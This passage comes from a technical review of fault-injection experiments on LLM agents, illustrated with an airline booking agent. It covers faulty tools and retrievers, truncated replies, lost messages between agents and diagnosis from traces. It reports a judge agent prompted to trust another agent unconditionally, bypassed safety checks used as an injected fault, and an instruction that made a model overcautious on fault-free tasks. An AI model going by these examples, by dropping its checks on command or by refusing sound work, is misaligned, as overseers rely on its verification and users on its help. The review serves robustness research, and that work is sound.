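An adoption rate also doesn't measure how useful the tool was to begin with. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) included a control in which the agent received no feedback from the tool. It found that persistently misleading results could make agents do worse than agents that got no feedback, even when working tools had helped them. An airline could use a similar control to decide whether to switch off a doubtful tool or keep using it.

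### Faults that no agent could detect

One objection to these experiments is that the agent cannot detect some silent faults. If the flight search omits half of the day's flights and every related query omits the same ones, a careful agent will give the same wrong answer as a careless one. Counting this as misplaced trust would blame the model for a mistake it could not have avoided.

In an extreme test, He and colleagues altered the authoritative record to agree with the false result, which removed the contradiction. Adoption of the wrong product option rose from 22 to all 25 runs, and adoption of the false flight change rose from 47 to all 56. These 100% rates therefore don't measure the agent's judgement.

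The researchers answer this objection with a rule for choosing cases. A case qualifies only if the agent could obtain valid counterevidence before first use, using the tools, permissions and information it has. In the notation above, at least one permitted sequence of steps must give *e* < *u* < ∞. The researchers had to record such a sequence for each case, starting from the point where the fault occurs. They screened candidates in a fixed order until they had 30 qualifying cases for each type of fault. If they could not find a suitable sequence, they left the case out but did not conclude that the fault was undetectable.

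The rule makes a test possible to pass, but it may still be unreasonable to expect an agent to pass it. In the flight-change case, according to the tool's description, a success message means the update has been saved. A human travel agent might trust that message too. Rereading the record after every update would catch the fault, but it would add a call to each change even when everything worked.

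Some detectable faults require much more suspicion. In the main experiment by Dip and colleagues, each reply was well formed and consistent with itself, so the agent could expose the error only by sending further queries. Suppose an agent asks how many flights leave before noon. A correct service must satisfy:

*N*(before noon) + *N*(not before noon) = *N*(all)

If there are 12 flights and the service ignores the time of day, all three queries return 12. The counts for the two parts of the day should add up to the total, but 12 + 12 is not 12, so something must be wrong. The check misses errors that change all three counts if the two parts still add up to the total.

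Asking a model to run this check itself can make it too cautious. When Dip and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to do so, its rate of wrong answers under faults fell from 89.4% to 2.5%, but its rate of correct answers on tasks without a fault also fell, from 98.6% to 29.2%. The instruction would look very successful in an experiment that measured only how often the agent adopted wrong results, so experiments also need runs without a fault to measure how much useful work the agent stops doing.

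Chaos experiments can still include faults that the agent cannot detect, provided that the hypothesis is about the whole service rather than the model's judgement. A customer booked on the wrong flight suffers the same harm whether or not the agent could have known. If the agent cannot detect a fault, the engineers need to repair the tool or add a check outside the model.

Warning the model may not be enough, even when there is good evidence of a fault. Dip and colleagues ran the counting check in the program around seven open-weight models. Attaching a warning to suspect results left 70.1% of answers wrong, while withholding those results left 1.7% wrong. In nearly all the remaining runs with results withheld, the agent said that it could not determine the answer, so withholding prevented wrong answers but rarely led to correct ones. It was also much less effective on six new types of fault,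 some of which the check could not detect, leaving 24.5% of answers wrong.

For the airline, a similar check could read the reservation after every update and stop the agent from confirming a change that the record does not show. Engineers could test the check by blocking updates as He and colleagues did, then counting the false confirmations that still reach customers and the real changes that the check wrongly stops the agent from confirming.

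## Controlled experiments with failing retrievers

A retriever can give an airline agent the wrong rules without returning an error. If flight changes were free last year but now carry a fee, an agent that reads last year's policy page will quote the wrong price, even if every other tool works.

### Why a failed search looks like a successful one

Many retrievers first cut the documents into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When the agent sends a query, the model turns that into a vector *q* too. The retriever then scores each passage vector *d*, often by the cosine of the angle between the two:

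*s*(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The retriever sorts the passages by score and returns the top *k*, for example five. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the query but also produces a ranked list.

The retriever returns the five highest-ranked passages even if none of them is useful. If the airline has no rule about cellos, a search for cellos may return passages on sports equipment and pets. Engineers can set a minimum score, but scores are a poor guide to whether a search has failed. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, trained a detector on BM25 scores and set it to reject results for at most about 5% of answerable questions. With one agent, it flagged a failed search on only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 37% in another. A language model that judged the passages flagged 61% and 71%,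 but it also rejected the results for about a third of the answerable questions.

### Five faults and how to inject them

In the table, abstaining means telling the user that the agent can't answer.

| Fault | How to inject it | Graceful degradation |
|---|---|---|
| No results | Replace the list with an empty one | Try another query, then say that the search found nothing |
| Irrelevant results | Return passages that answer an unrelated question | Search again, and abstain if that fails too |
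| Stale results | Replace a current document with an earlier version | Check whether the document still applies, or warn that it may not |
| Contradictory results | Add a passage that disagrees with the correct one | Look for a more authoritative source, or report the disagreement |
| Missing key document | Delete it and let the next-best passages fill the list | Answer what the evidence supports and name the gap |

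Only the empty list gives the agent an obvious sign of trouble, but it could mean either that the airline has no such rule or that the search is broken.

### Answering without the right document

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated wrong answers caused by inadequate retrieved text from those where the model used adequate text badly. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified contexts this way with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples.

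The models, which are now old, often answered when the context was insufficient. Retrieval also made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of each drop is desirable, because the documents answered some of the questions.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would also lose correct answers. The models were right in 35–62% of such cases. Most of these correct answers came from what the models had learned in training, and some were lucky guesses. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

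They classified contexts without altering them, so the questions with insufficient context may also have been harder. Chandradevan and colleagues avoided this problem by running each of 557 questions twice, once with a complete index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once without the articles that contained the answer. With those articles removed, the search tool still returned a full list of results.

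With the articles missing, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on an average of 24.4% of questions and gave wrong answers to 64.5%. When the researchers made the tool return a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information, abstention rose to 83.7% and wrong answers fell to 10.5%. Returning an empty list worked nearly as well, with 79.4% abstention. Returning the irrelevant passages with a warning raised abstention only to 29.2%.

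The message had little effect on two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which abstained on 1.4% of questions without it and 3.2% with it. They answered from memory instead, and were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%, although the automatic scoring somewhat overstates wrong answers. Telling them in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence worked better, but they still abstained on only 17.3% of questions.

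Models may abstain less when given partly relevant text than when given irrelevant text. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models fixed sets of passages for difficult research questions. Gemma 4 abstained in 57.8% of responses when the passages were merely on topic, and in 42.6% when they came from relevant documents but left out the answer. Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss showed the same pattern, while Nemotron abstained less than 1% of the time in both cases. Most of these conversations also included an earlier wrong guess, which may have affected the rates.

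### Searching again

An agent that gets poor results can try another query. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested this by replacing the search tool with a language model that wrote one document per query. They controlled what share of the documents were relevant and what share were true, and ran 12 systems on 400 questions.

When every document was irrelevant, wrong answers from Search-R1, a small model trained to search, rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano more often failed without giving a wrong answer. At low reasoning effort they tended to abstain, and at high effort they tended to keep searching until they reached the limit of 100 tool calls.

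Relevant but false documents were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, another small search agent, abstained in 38.0% of runs with irrelevant documents but in only 15.2% of runs with false ones.

Rousseau and colleagues propose a score that gives credit for abstaining when the evidence is bad. Let *ρ* be the share of documents that are relevant, multiplied by the share that are true and the share from sources that look trustworthy. The score for a run is:

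- 1 for a correct answer
- 1 − *ρ* for abstaining or reaching the search limit
- 0 for a wrong or malformed answer

Abstaining scores 0.5 if half the documents are irrelevant and the rest of the evidence is sound, and 1 if all the documents are irrelevant. An agent that says "I don't know" immediately gets the same score as one that says it after 100 fruitless searches, so an airline would need to count the searches separately.

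More searching does not always bring new evidence. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a run in which 12 rounds of searching returned 60 results but only 28 different documents. An agent may also keep searching when it already has the evidence it needs. Nemotron reached its search limit without answering in 19 of 51 runs, even though Pagadala and colleagues had put the decisive passage in its context from the start.

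These experiments also need a control without a retriever. Even when every relevant document was false, GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered 60% of one set of Wikipedia questions correctly, presumably from memory. On the harder research questions, the systems' success rates fell almost to zero.

### Outdated and contradictory documents

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied genuine guidance that had gone out of date. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had changed, then gave models the old guidance on questions the models had answered correctly without it.

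The old guidance overturned 37% of these answers for a Qwen model and 30% for a Llama model. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. An airline has good reason to give its agent this instruction, since the airline's current rules should override the model's memory. Models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so their problem was telling which documents still applied.

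In 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the document the same and changed only the question's date, so that the guidance was either still valid or already replaced. The models' answers changed little. Once the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

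Engineers can also deal with old documents before the model sees them. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could rank the old version higher. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested a system that removes a fact from the store once a newer one replaces it. It gave outdated answers to at most 3% of questions. Ordinary retrieval gave them to 15–40% when the model had to answer and 5–30% when it could abstain, so letting the model abstain can make a stale index look more up to date than it is.

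An agent that retrieves contradictory documents at least has a chance to notice the problem. When Rousseau and colleagues made half the documents false, the true ones shared the same evidence and the false ones did not agree with each other, so repeated searches could reveal the consistent answer. Real errors may be more consistent, for example if several pages repeat an old fee. Even strong counterevidence may not stop an agent from accepting a false document, as with the false tool results that agents adopted. *DRNoise* (2026) found that one plausible conflicting document could mislead research agents on tasks they had previously solved, sometimes after they had retrieved decisive evidence against it.

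### Which recovery methods helped

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares ways to recover from faults. An orchestrator is the program around the model that runs the tools and handles failures. The one in this paper classifies each failure and chooses a response to match. If the context is stale, it repeats the search or tries another source. If the evidence is contradictory, it consults an independent source. A verifier also checks each answer, and if it rejects one, the system searches for supporting evidence and answers again.

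The main experiments used 100 simulated tasks and no live language model. The first two columns below count only runs with a fault, while the last also includes runs without one:

| Method | Success with stale context | Success with contradictory evidence | Success with wrong but plausible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 0% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Retry | 73.1% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| Alternate reasoning and acting | 79.4% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
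| Plan again from the start | 64.6% | 68.6% | 84.5% |
| Matched response with verifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The matched responses did best, but the test made stale and contradictory evidence easier to handle than it would normally be. Both faults were announced failures, meaning they came with a signal the orchestrator could detect. The injector also drew faults afresh on each attempt, so a retry could often clear them, whereas retrying would not fix an index that stays out of date.

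The wrong but plausible outputs had no such signal, and only the verifier helped. Without it, the self-healing orchestrator returned undetected wrong answers in 17.6% of runs, slightly more than the other methods, and with it the orchestrator returned none. However, the verifier used the tasks' own success criteria, which a deployed agent would not have. In a small test with a live model, retrying, replanning and the matched responses all succeeded in every run, so the test could not show which was best.

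### Records of past incidents

Retrieved records can also influence what an agent does. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) tested an agent that repairs faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software on a group of machines. Before its first tool call, the agent retrieves reports on similar past incidents, including what it did and whether that worked. Each run gets a score from 0 to 1 for detecting, diagnosing and fixing the fault without causing new problems.

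For the control group, the researchers replaced the embedding model with one that produced meaningless vectors. A distance limit then removed every result, so the agent received no past incidents. The comparison therefore also shows how the agent copes with a retriever that returns nothing.

With 20 runs per group for each type of fault, the average scores were:

| Injected fault | With past incidents | Without | Difference |
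|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key in a stored secret | 0.863 | 0.805 | +0.058 |
| Processor limit set too low | 0.682 | 0.592 | +0.091 |
| Misconfigured readiness check | 0.858 | 0.889 | −0.032 |
| All three | 0.801 | 0.762 | +0.039 |

Only the result for the missing key was statistically significant. The researchers tested whether the agent would improve steadily, across different faults, as its collection of incidents grew. Under the criteria they had set in advance, the overall outcome counted as mixed.

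In another 360 runs, Odmark and colleagues limited the search to the nearest 5 or 15 incidents, or allowed all of them. Past incidents helped with the missing key at all three settings, even with only five incidents. With the processor limit, the estimated effect was negative at all three settings and again in a larger test with 40 runs per group, but none of these results was significant. They suggest that the retriever mostly found incidents about memory limits, which use similar words, and that these led the agent to raise the wrong limit. This is plausible, but the data do not establish that retrieval did harm.

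The results contradict the idea that more records reliably improve the agent, but they do not show that retrieval is useless. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, is roughly −0.02 to 0.10, which is consistent with either a slight loss or a useful gain.

An earlier analysis of the agent's production runs had credited retrieval with a 19% improvement. It compared incidents where the agent had found relevant records with incidents where it had not. The agent had often solved incidents of the first kind before, so they were probably easier for it. Switching retrieval off for the same faults removed this bias.

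The researchers also found a real retriever fault by accident. Their database index sometimes returned zero to three records when dozens should have matched. They noticed because supposedly identical runs retrieved very different numbers of records, and they fixed it by changing the type of index. Without repeated runs, they could have mistaken a broken retriever for evidence that past incidents don't help.

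### Choosing a steady state for retrieval

Each of the obvious candidates for a retriever's steady state misses some of the five faults or their effects:

| Measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Share of searches that return results | Every fault except an empty list |
| Similarity score of the top result | An old page that matches the query as well as the new one |
| Recall: share of the key documents in the top *k* | Whether the agent reads and uses them, and any stale copies beside them |
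| Share of contexts that are sufficient | False or outdated text that supports a wrong answer |
| Abstention rate | Wrong answers given with confidence |

Recall measures missing documents most directly, but better recall does not guarantee better answers. When Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from 5 to 20, recall rose by 8.6 percentage points and accuracy by only 0.5 (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0). When they put the page with the answer at the top of the list, the agents often did not open it. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated facts in agents' memory, found that ranking the possible fixes by a retrieval metric put them in the wrong order.

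*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of commercial AI search services, found that the services could cite pages they had failed to fetch, so a citation is not reliable evidence that retrieval worked.

The airline could instead keep a set of test questions for which it knows the current answer and the page that contains it. During an experiment, it could send these questions through both groups and measure how often the retriever finds the current page and how often the agent answers correctly, abstains or gives a wrong answer. It would have to update the set whenever a rule changed.

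## Controlled experiments with faulty model responses and agent messages

The model's reply can arrive damaged even if every tool and retriever works. The airline's customer may then get half an answer, or the program may receive a tool call it can't run. When several agents share a task, one agent's damaged reply also becomes the next agent's input.

### Changing a reply on its way to the agent

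Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, a program that alters a model's replies before they reach the agent. They describe the method on their project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*. Agents usually send requests to a model over HTTP, and AgentChaos replaces the function that sends them in a common software library. The request still goes to the real model, which replies normally. AgentChaos records the reply, alters it and passes it to the agent. The agent's own code doesn't change, and the fault reaches only the program that contains the replacement function.

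There are six basic faults. Each can affect either the text of a reply or a tool call inside it:

| Fault | What AgentChaos does to the reply | A real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Replaces it with a server error | The service is overloaded |
| Timeout | Makes it time out | The network is congested |
| Empty | Removes the content | A safety filter blocks the reply |
| Truncation | Cuts it off at 30% of its length | The connection breaks |
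| Corruption | Inserts garbled characters | Two programs use different text encodings |
| Schema | Returns data or a web page in the wrong format | A proxy server sends its own error page |

Four schedules control how persistent a fault is. A single fault affects the first matching reply, and a burst affects the first three. An intermittent fault affects each reply with a probability of 30%, and a persistent fault affects them all. Eight compound faults and nine used to test different positions in a run bring the total to 65 configurations. None covers the case where a provider changes the model itself without notice.

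Some of these faults are less realistic than the failures they are named after. In an example on the AgentChaos package page, an "HTTP 500" error arrives as the text of a reply. Retry code normally checks a reply's status code, not its wording, so if the status code still indicates success, only the model that reads the text next can recognise the error. Truncated replies can also lack a signal that a real service would provide. A model service normally labels a reply that has hit its length limit, but AgentChaos adds this label only in one of the compound faults. The basic truncation fault therefore seems to give no warning, although a real service often would.

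### What the damaged replies did

Tan and colleagues tested five agent systems with four models. MapCoder runs a planner, a coder and a debugger in turn. In AutoGen, one agent writes code and another runs it, and they repeat this as needed. In MAD, agents debate an answer, and EvoMAC revises its work over several rounds. Mini-SE is a single agent with tools.

The table shows how many percentage points each system lost on the programming benchmark HumanEval, averaged over the fault configurations:

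| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

On five other sets of programming, mathematics and general questions, again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, MapCoder lost 34 to 49 points and the other three lost 7 to 25. A single fault early in a run could lower MapCoder's success rate by up to 84 points. If the planner's reply breaks off, the coder works from an incomplete plan. In AutoGen, running the code can expose the mistake, and the first agent can then try again.

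Truncation did the most damage, since a plan that stops after a third of its steps can still look like a complete short plan. Agents often noticed more obvious faults, such as errors and timeouts, and retried. Garbled text, which is also easy to recognise, reduced performance by less than seven points.

Truncation was also the hardest fault to identify afterwards. Tan and colleagues tried diagnostic methods that identified the right type of fault in up to about half of all cases, but in only 4.3% of truncation cases. Someone who reads a short plan followed by bad code is likely to blame the model. An airline could avoid much of this confusion over real truncation by having its program check the length-limit label on every reply.

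### Does structure matter more than the model?

Tan and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture, not the model's ability, determines its robustness. They add that the systems rank in the same order with all four models, but their HumanEval results contradict this. MapCoder always comes last, but the order of the other three varies by model. EvoMAC lost the least performance of any system with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lost more than MAD and AutoGen with GPT-5.2.

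The conclusion about architecture also depends on MapCoder. With any of the four models, MapCoder lost 28 to 31 points more than the most robust system. Among the other three systems, changing the architecture while keeping the model made a difference of at most 5.7 points, and changing the model while keeping the architecture made a difference of up to 6.5. The results therefore show that MapCoder was fragile with four capable models, but not that architecture generally matters more than the model.

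Different tasks are only a small part of the problem, because four of the five systems ran the same six benchmarks. The fifth, Mini-SE, ran SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks, and lost only 0.87 points. This small loss is weak evidence for the advantages of a single agent, because an agent that solves fewer tasks to begin with has fewer successes to lose.

The team rebuilt all five systems on one framework, according to its code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, so the framework effects suspected in the MCP experiment cannot explain the gap. But MapCoder also has five agents, more than any of the others, and more calls mean more chances for an intermittent fault. If each call has a 30% chance of a fault, a system that makes two calls has a 51% chance of at least one, and a system that makes five has an 83% chance. The evaluation also leaves out tasks in which the fault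 never occurred. As in the earlier tool experiments, this can make the remaining tasks unrepresentative, especially for faults that only long runs encounter. A fairer test would include several pipelines and give each system the same number of damaged replies.

### Faults in instructions, plans and message routing

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems, each run with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They did this by editing the agents' instructions, using another model to rewrite an agent's output before the next agent read it, or changing where messages went. Of the three systems, MetaGPT writes software in stages and keeps all messages in a shared pool. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge sends doubtful answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents playing a user and an assistant shop on a simulated website.

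The structures helped with different faults. When Jia and colleagues removed important information from a message, MetaGPT still completed over 90% of the tasks it had solved without a fault, because later agents could find the information in the shared pool. Camel, which has no such pool, completed about 67%. When the fault was a plan that could not work, Table-Critic's correction loop kept its score above 89%, while MetaGPT's score fell to 56% with GPT-5 and 44% with DeepSeek-V3.

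The different tasks are a serious problem here. MetaGPT wrote programs while Table-Critic read tables, so the gap might come from the tasks instead of the correction loop. Jia and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition and scored only the tasks that had succeeded without a fault, some of which had succeeded by luck. In the airline example, where 60% of tasks always succeed and the other 40% succeed half the time, 80 tasks in 100 would succeed in the first run, but only about 70 of those would succeed again. A harmless fault would therefore score 0.875. A second set of runs without a fault would have measured this effect.

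Faults in message routing did the least damage. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes when Jia and colleagues sent messages in circles, duplicated them or delivered them to the wrong agents. They could test these faults only in MetaGPT, whose normal code already filters out duplicate and irrelevant messages. They did not alter the content of messages or test lost messages.

A much more harmful fault disabled the checking. In Table-Critic, the researchers told the judge to trust another agent unconditionally, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the judge obeyed and the system kept only 6% of its successes. With DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored the instruction, the system kept 71%. This shows that a checking agent adds no protection if it follows a prompt to accept what it is supposed to check. It is not a good reason to use a less obedient model, which might ignore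 good instructions too.

### Lost and altered messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares structures better, because every structure ran the same 100 tasks with the same three models. The tasks included shopping, managing an online shop and fixing software. Fault-free runs also passed through the injector, which makes them null injections.

The experiments used three workflows. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a deciding agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor instructs the worker and checks the evidence itself. The flat workflow is like the sequential one, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

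In the main experiment, the researchers either dropped the request to the worker or interfered with its reply so that the evidence was missing, late, out of date, incomplete or wrong. Across 15,882 runs with a fault, the flat workflow succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

The extra path explains this gap. It carried a copy of the evidence made before the injector altered anything, so the deciding agent received good evidence by design. When the evidence message was lost, the flat workflow's success rate was about 66 points higher than those of the other two. When the fault occurred before the copy was made, the advantage was less than one point.

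A further comparison placed the same fault at three different points. The table shows success rates for managing the online shop with DeepSeek V4 Flash, using only tasks that succeeded without a fault:

| Workflow | Request to the worker lost | Tool result lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 91% | 72% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 95% | 63% | 0% |
| Flat | 87% | 76% | 94% |

A lost tool result often did no lasting harm because the worker was still using the website and could look again. In the sequential and hierarchical workflows, 82 of 110 runs received another table of data after the loss, and 74 of these succeeded. All 28 runs that did not receive another table failed. By the time the worker sent its evidence, it had finished with the website, and none of the 110 matching runs made another tool call. In three of the other four groups of tasks, the workflows never recovered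 from a lost request or tool result.

These success rates don't measure graceful degradation. For tasks that depend on evidence, a run could be scored as a failure even with the right answer if the required evidence had not arrived, so failure is almost certain when the only path for that evidence is broken. A workflow that stopped and reported the missing message would also count as a failure.

Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of 8,335 failures with complete records were silent, meaning they gave no immediate warning. The rate was 76.2% when the evidence was incomplete and zero when it was late or missing. In one case, the verifier accepted a correctly formatted message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

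Network damage rarely produces an incomplete or false message that still looks normal. Such a message is more likely to come from an agent or the program around it. In separate tests, the researchers corrupted data at the network level, and no agent accepted a corrupted message. Most of these faults had no visible effect because network software checks for damaged data.

The task also affected which fault did more harm. In the flat workflow, false evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software runs, while incomplete evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all software runs to fail. An airline could not safely use either result to predict how its own agents would cope.

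The experiment supports the importance of structure more firmly than AgentChaos does, at least when information goes missing. Among 1,408 matched cases with a fault, switching to the flat workflow rescued 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%, since even a very good model can't use evidence it never receives. However, all three models came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, and the extra path avoided the injected fault.

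When the researchers removed that advantage, the benefit disappeared. In one test, they corrupted the evidence on every path, leaving no correct copy, and the flat workflow failed in all 18 runs. Checking the evidence and fetching it again from the source if something was missing did help. In a small test on a discussion website, this raised success with incomplete evidence from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without a fault. For lost requests, sending the request again worked better.

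### When a second agent helps

A second agent can correct an error or pass it on. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes agents that replace a correct answer with a wrong one. An airline that adds a checking agent therefore has to measure both the mistakes the agent catches and the correct answers it makes wrong.

An agent's ability to check anything depends first on what it can see. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split 120 arithmetic problems into four steps: extract the numbers, set up the calculation, compute the result and format the answer. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message, and they put a wrong value into the first message. They then repeated the test while showing the original problem to more of the later agents.

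With the model Phi-4, accuracy under the fault rose from 19% to 58% when all the later agents could see the problem. Accuracy without a fault stayed at about 83%, so the extra information specifically helped the agents recover. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 21% to 60% under the fault, but it also rose from 57% to 87% without one. Much of that gain came from repairing a badly designed pipeline. A single call to Qwen3-14B that simply asked for the answer scored 83%.

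Bu and colleagues also added an inspector to check the work. When the inspector could not see the original problem, it changed no answers with either Qwen model. When it could, accuracy with Qwen3-14B was 61 points higher, but the agents may have been solving the problem again instead of finding the mistake. On Phi-4, the agents did better when the researchers replaced the faulty message with a line that contained no information, so the faulty message was only a distraction. The models were small and had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger ones might find more errors by inspection.

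Agents do not always use the evidence they have. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave agents their own evidence and a draft answer from another agent. The five models gave 2,667 correct answers without the draft, and got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong with it. In the worst combination of model and task, the share was 32%. The overall figure seems to include items where the draft was correct, so the risk from a wrong draft is probably higher.

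The researchers examined 82 cases in which an agent lost a correct answer, and in 77 of them it had copied the specific wrong answer in the draft. Chance was not the main reason for the losses, since on a set of database questions GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers after reading the draft and two when it got a second attempt without the draft.

Calling the draft an "unverified tool output" made no clear difference, nor did telling the agent to prioritize the evidence. Agents that answered before reading the draft still often switched to the wrong answer. Pointing out exactly where the draft went wrong helped, but this requires already knowing where the error is.

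Hiding drafts can also lower accuracy, because most of them are useful. On the database questions, hiding a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, but hiding a correct one lowered it by about twice as much. A detector would therefore have to be right about 66% of the time when it flags a draft for the gains to offset the losses. On one set of questions that required several documents, the threshold was 94%.

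Agents can also detect an error without repairing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In about a third of them, agents detected the problem but never removed its effects. In most of the runs, no agent used evidence that was already available and could have stopped the error.

For the airline, these results favour a checking agent that reads the customer's request and the current reservation before it sees the first agent's summary. If the two agents disagree, the program should look up the reservation again rather than ask them to settle it.

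Engineers may not have to test every combination of agents and faults. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input and used the results to predict how errors spread through six workflows. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed spread (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model. They used three Qwen models and questions with known answers, so the method still needs to be tested on agents that change records.

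### Finding the fault afterwards

In a planned experiment, the injector's log shows which component failed, but in a real incident engineers have only the trace, a record of each call with its timing, status, input and output. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can work out about a failure from a trace. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, is separate from AgentChaos. Of its 275 traces, which come from five multi-agent systems, 250 have one of ten faults and 25 have none.

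The researchers removed every marker that would reveal the injection. They then asked five models to rank the likely faults and name the component responsible. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty cases, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%.

Its results varied greatly between faults:

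| Injected fault | Right fault among the top three guesses (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Message to another agent times out | 23 |
| Tool is 15 seconds late | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Reply from another agent is 15 seconds late | 7 |
| Tool returns altered content | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
| Agent repeats the same call | 2 |
| Safety check is bypassed | 1 |
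| Oversized reply fills the model's context | 0 |

The model easily identified announced failures but did poorly on some others, even though the trace contained evidence of them. The trace listed how long each call took and how often an identical call occurred. A simple program could look for three identical calls, but the model usually missed them. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a program, so their results show only the limits of diagnosis by a general-purpose model.

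A trace of the same task without a fault sometimes helped identify the fault. With it, Qwen3-14B included the right fault among its top three guesses 55 percentage points more often for oversized replies and 35 points more often for slow tools. The extra trace did not help with bypassed safety checks. If a request is harmless, a working check also approves it, so the two traces look the same. Altered content became slightly harder to identify, perhaps because a plausible false result looks much like an ordinary difference between runs.

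The agents ran on a local model at temperature zero, which made the comparison unusually clean. With a hosted model, engineers could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the fault. The diagnosis also varies between runs. When Zhang and colleagues reran DeepSeek-v4-pro on the same traces, its first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

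## Experiments that replay tool calls or make the model deterministic

Two runs of the same agent can differ because the tools return different results or because the model generates different text. Engineers can record the tools' replies and replay them in later runs, and they can run the model on software that always produces the same tokens from the same input. Both methods make the effect of a fault easier to see, but they test the agent under narrower conditions than real use.

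### Replaying the tools' replies

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) is an open-source program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools. It runs the agent on one task up to three times. In the clean run, the agent uses its real tools and AgentCheck stores every reply. In the faulted run, AgentCheck returns the stored replies but changes one of them. In the mitigated run, it injects the same fault with a protection, such as automatic retries, switched on.

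AgentCheck stores each reply under the tool's name, the arguments and the number of the call. If *K* is this store, the agent's call number *i* in the faulted run returns:

- *g*(*K*[tool, arguments, *i*]) if (tool, *i*) = *p*
- *K*[tool, arguments, *i*] otherwise

Here *p* is the call the engineer chooses to break, and *g* is the function that damages the reply, for example by replacing it with a timeout error.

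Replay works only while the agent repeats its earlier calls. Suppose the airline agent searched for flights on 3 May in the clean run, and an injected error makes it try 4 May instead. The store has no matching reply, so AgentCheck sends the call to the real tool. The agent can then carry on, but the flight list may have changed since the clean run. A live call to the update tool could also change a real booking. Mazumder and Lia intend live comparisons for tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox.

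*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), another record-and-replay program, is stricter. An engineer chooses which steps run again and which come from the recording. If the agent makes more or fewer calls to a recorded tool than it did in the recording, the replay stops with an error. This prevents old and new data from mixing accidentally, but it would also stop many tests of recovery, because an agent often has to make extra calls to recover from a fault.

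### One timeout and its repeat

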